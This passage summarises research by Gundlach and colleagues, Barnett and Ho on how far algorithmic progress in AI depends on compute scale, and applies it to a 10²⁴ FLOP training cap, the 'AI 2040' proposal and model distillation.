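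Gundlach and colleagues expect a larger effect. If most gains depend on scale, limits on compute from regulation, energy or chip supply may substantially slow algorithmic progress, because developers would get less from each method and find it harder to recognise the good ones. The largest developers would also gain the most from new methods. This conclusion relies on extrapolating from tiny models. The study also stops at 2023 and doesn't measure gains from post-training.

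Barnett's findings and those of Gundlach and colleagues are compatible, because discovering a method and benefiting from it can take very different amounts of compute. A country under export controls could read about the Transformer, or even invent it, with a few processors, but it would gain less from it if it could train only small models.

Forethought applies this reasoning to two policy proposals. One is an international agreement to limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. If efficiency improves 3× a year regardless of scale, then after five years a run at the limit would match a run of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. If half of that progress, counted in doublings, depends on growing compute, it would match a run of only about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The cap would then stay effective for longer than its designers expected, and the case for also restricting research would be weaker.

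The other proposal, *AI 2040*, would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought expects this to work less well than its supporters hope, because larger runs make scale-dependent methods easier to notice. In Gundlach and colleagues' example, the gain over an LSTM rises 63% each time compute grows about fourfold. If a new method followed the same pattern, a millionfold increase in compute would multiply its gain by about 120. A 1.5× gain, which researchers might overlook, would grow to about 180×.

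If new training runs were capped, developers below the cap could also distill earlier models to catch up with them, perhaps much faster than 3× a year. Ho points out that distillation does not by itself take developers beyond the abilities of the larger model, so a cap could limit progress at the frontier but do little to stop existing abilities from spreading.
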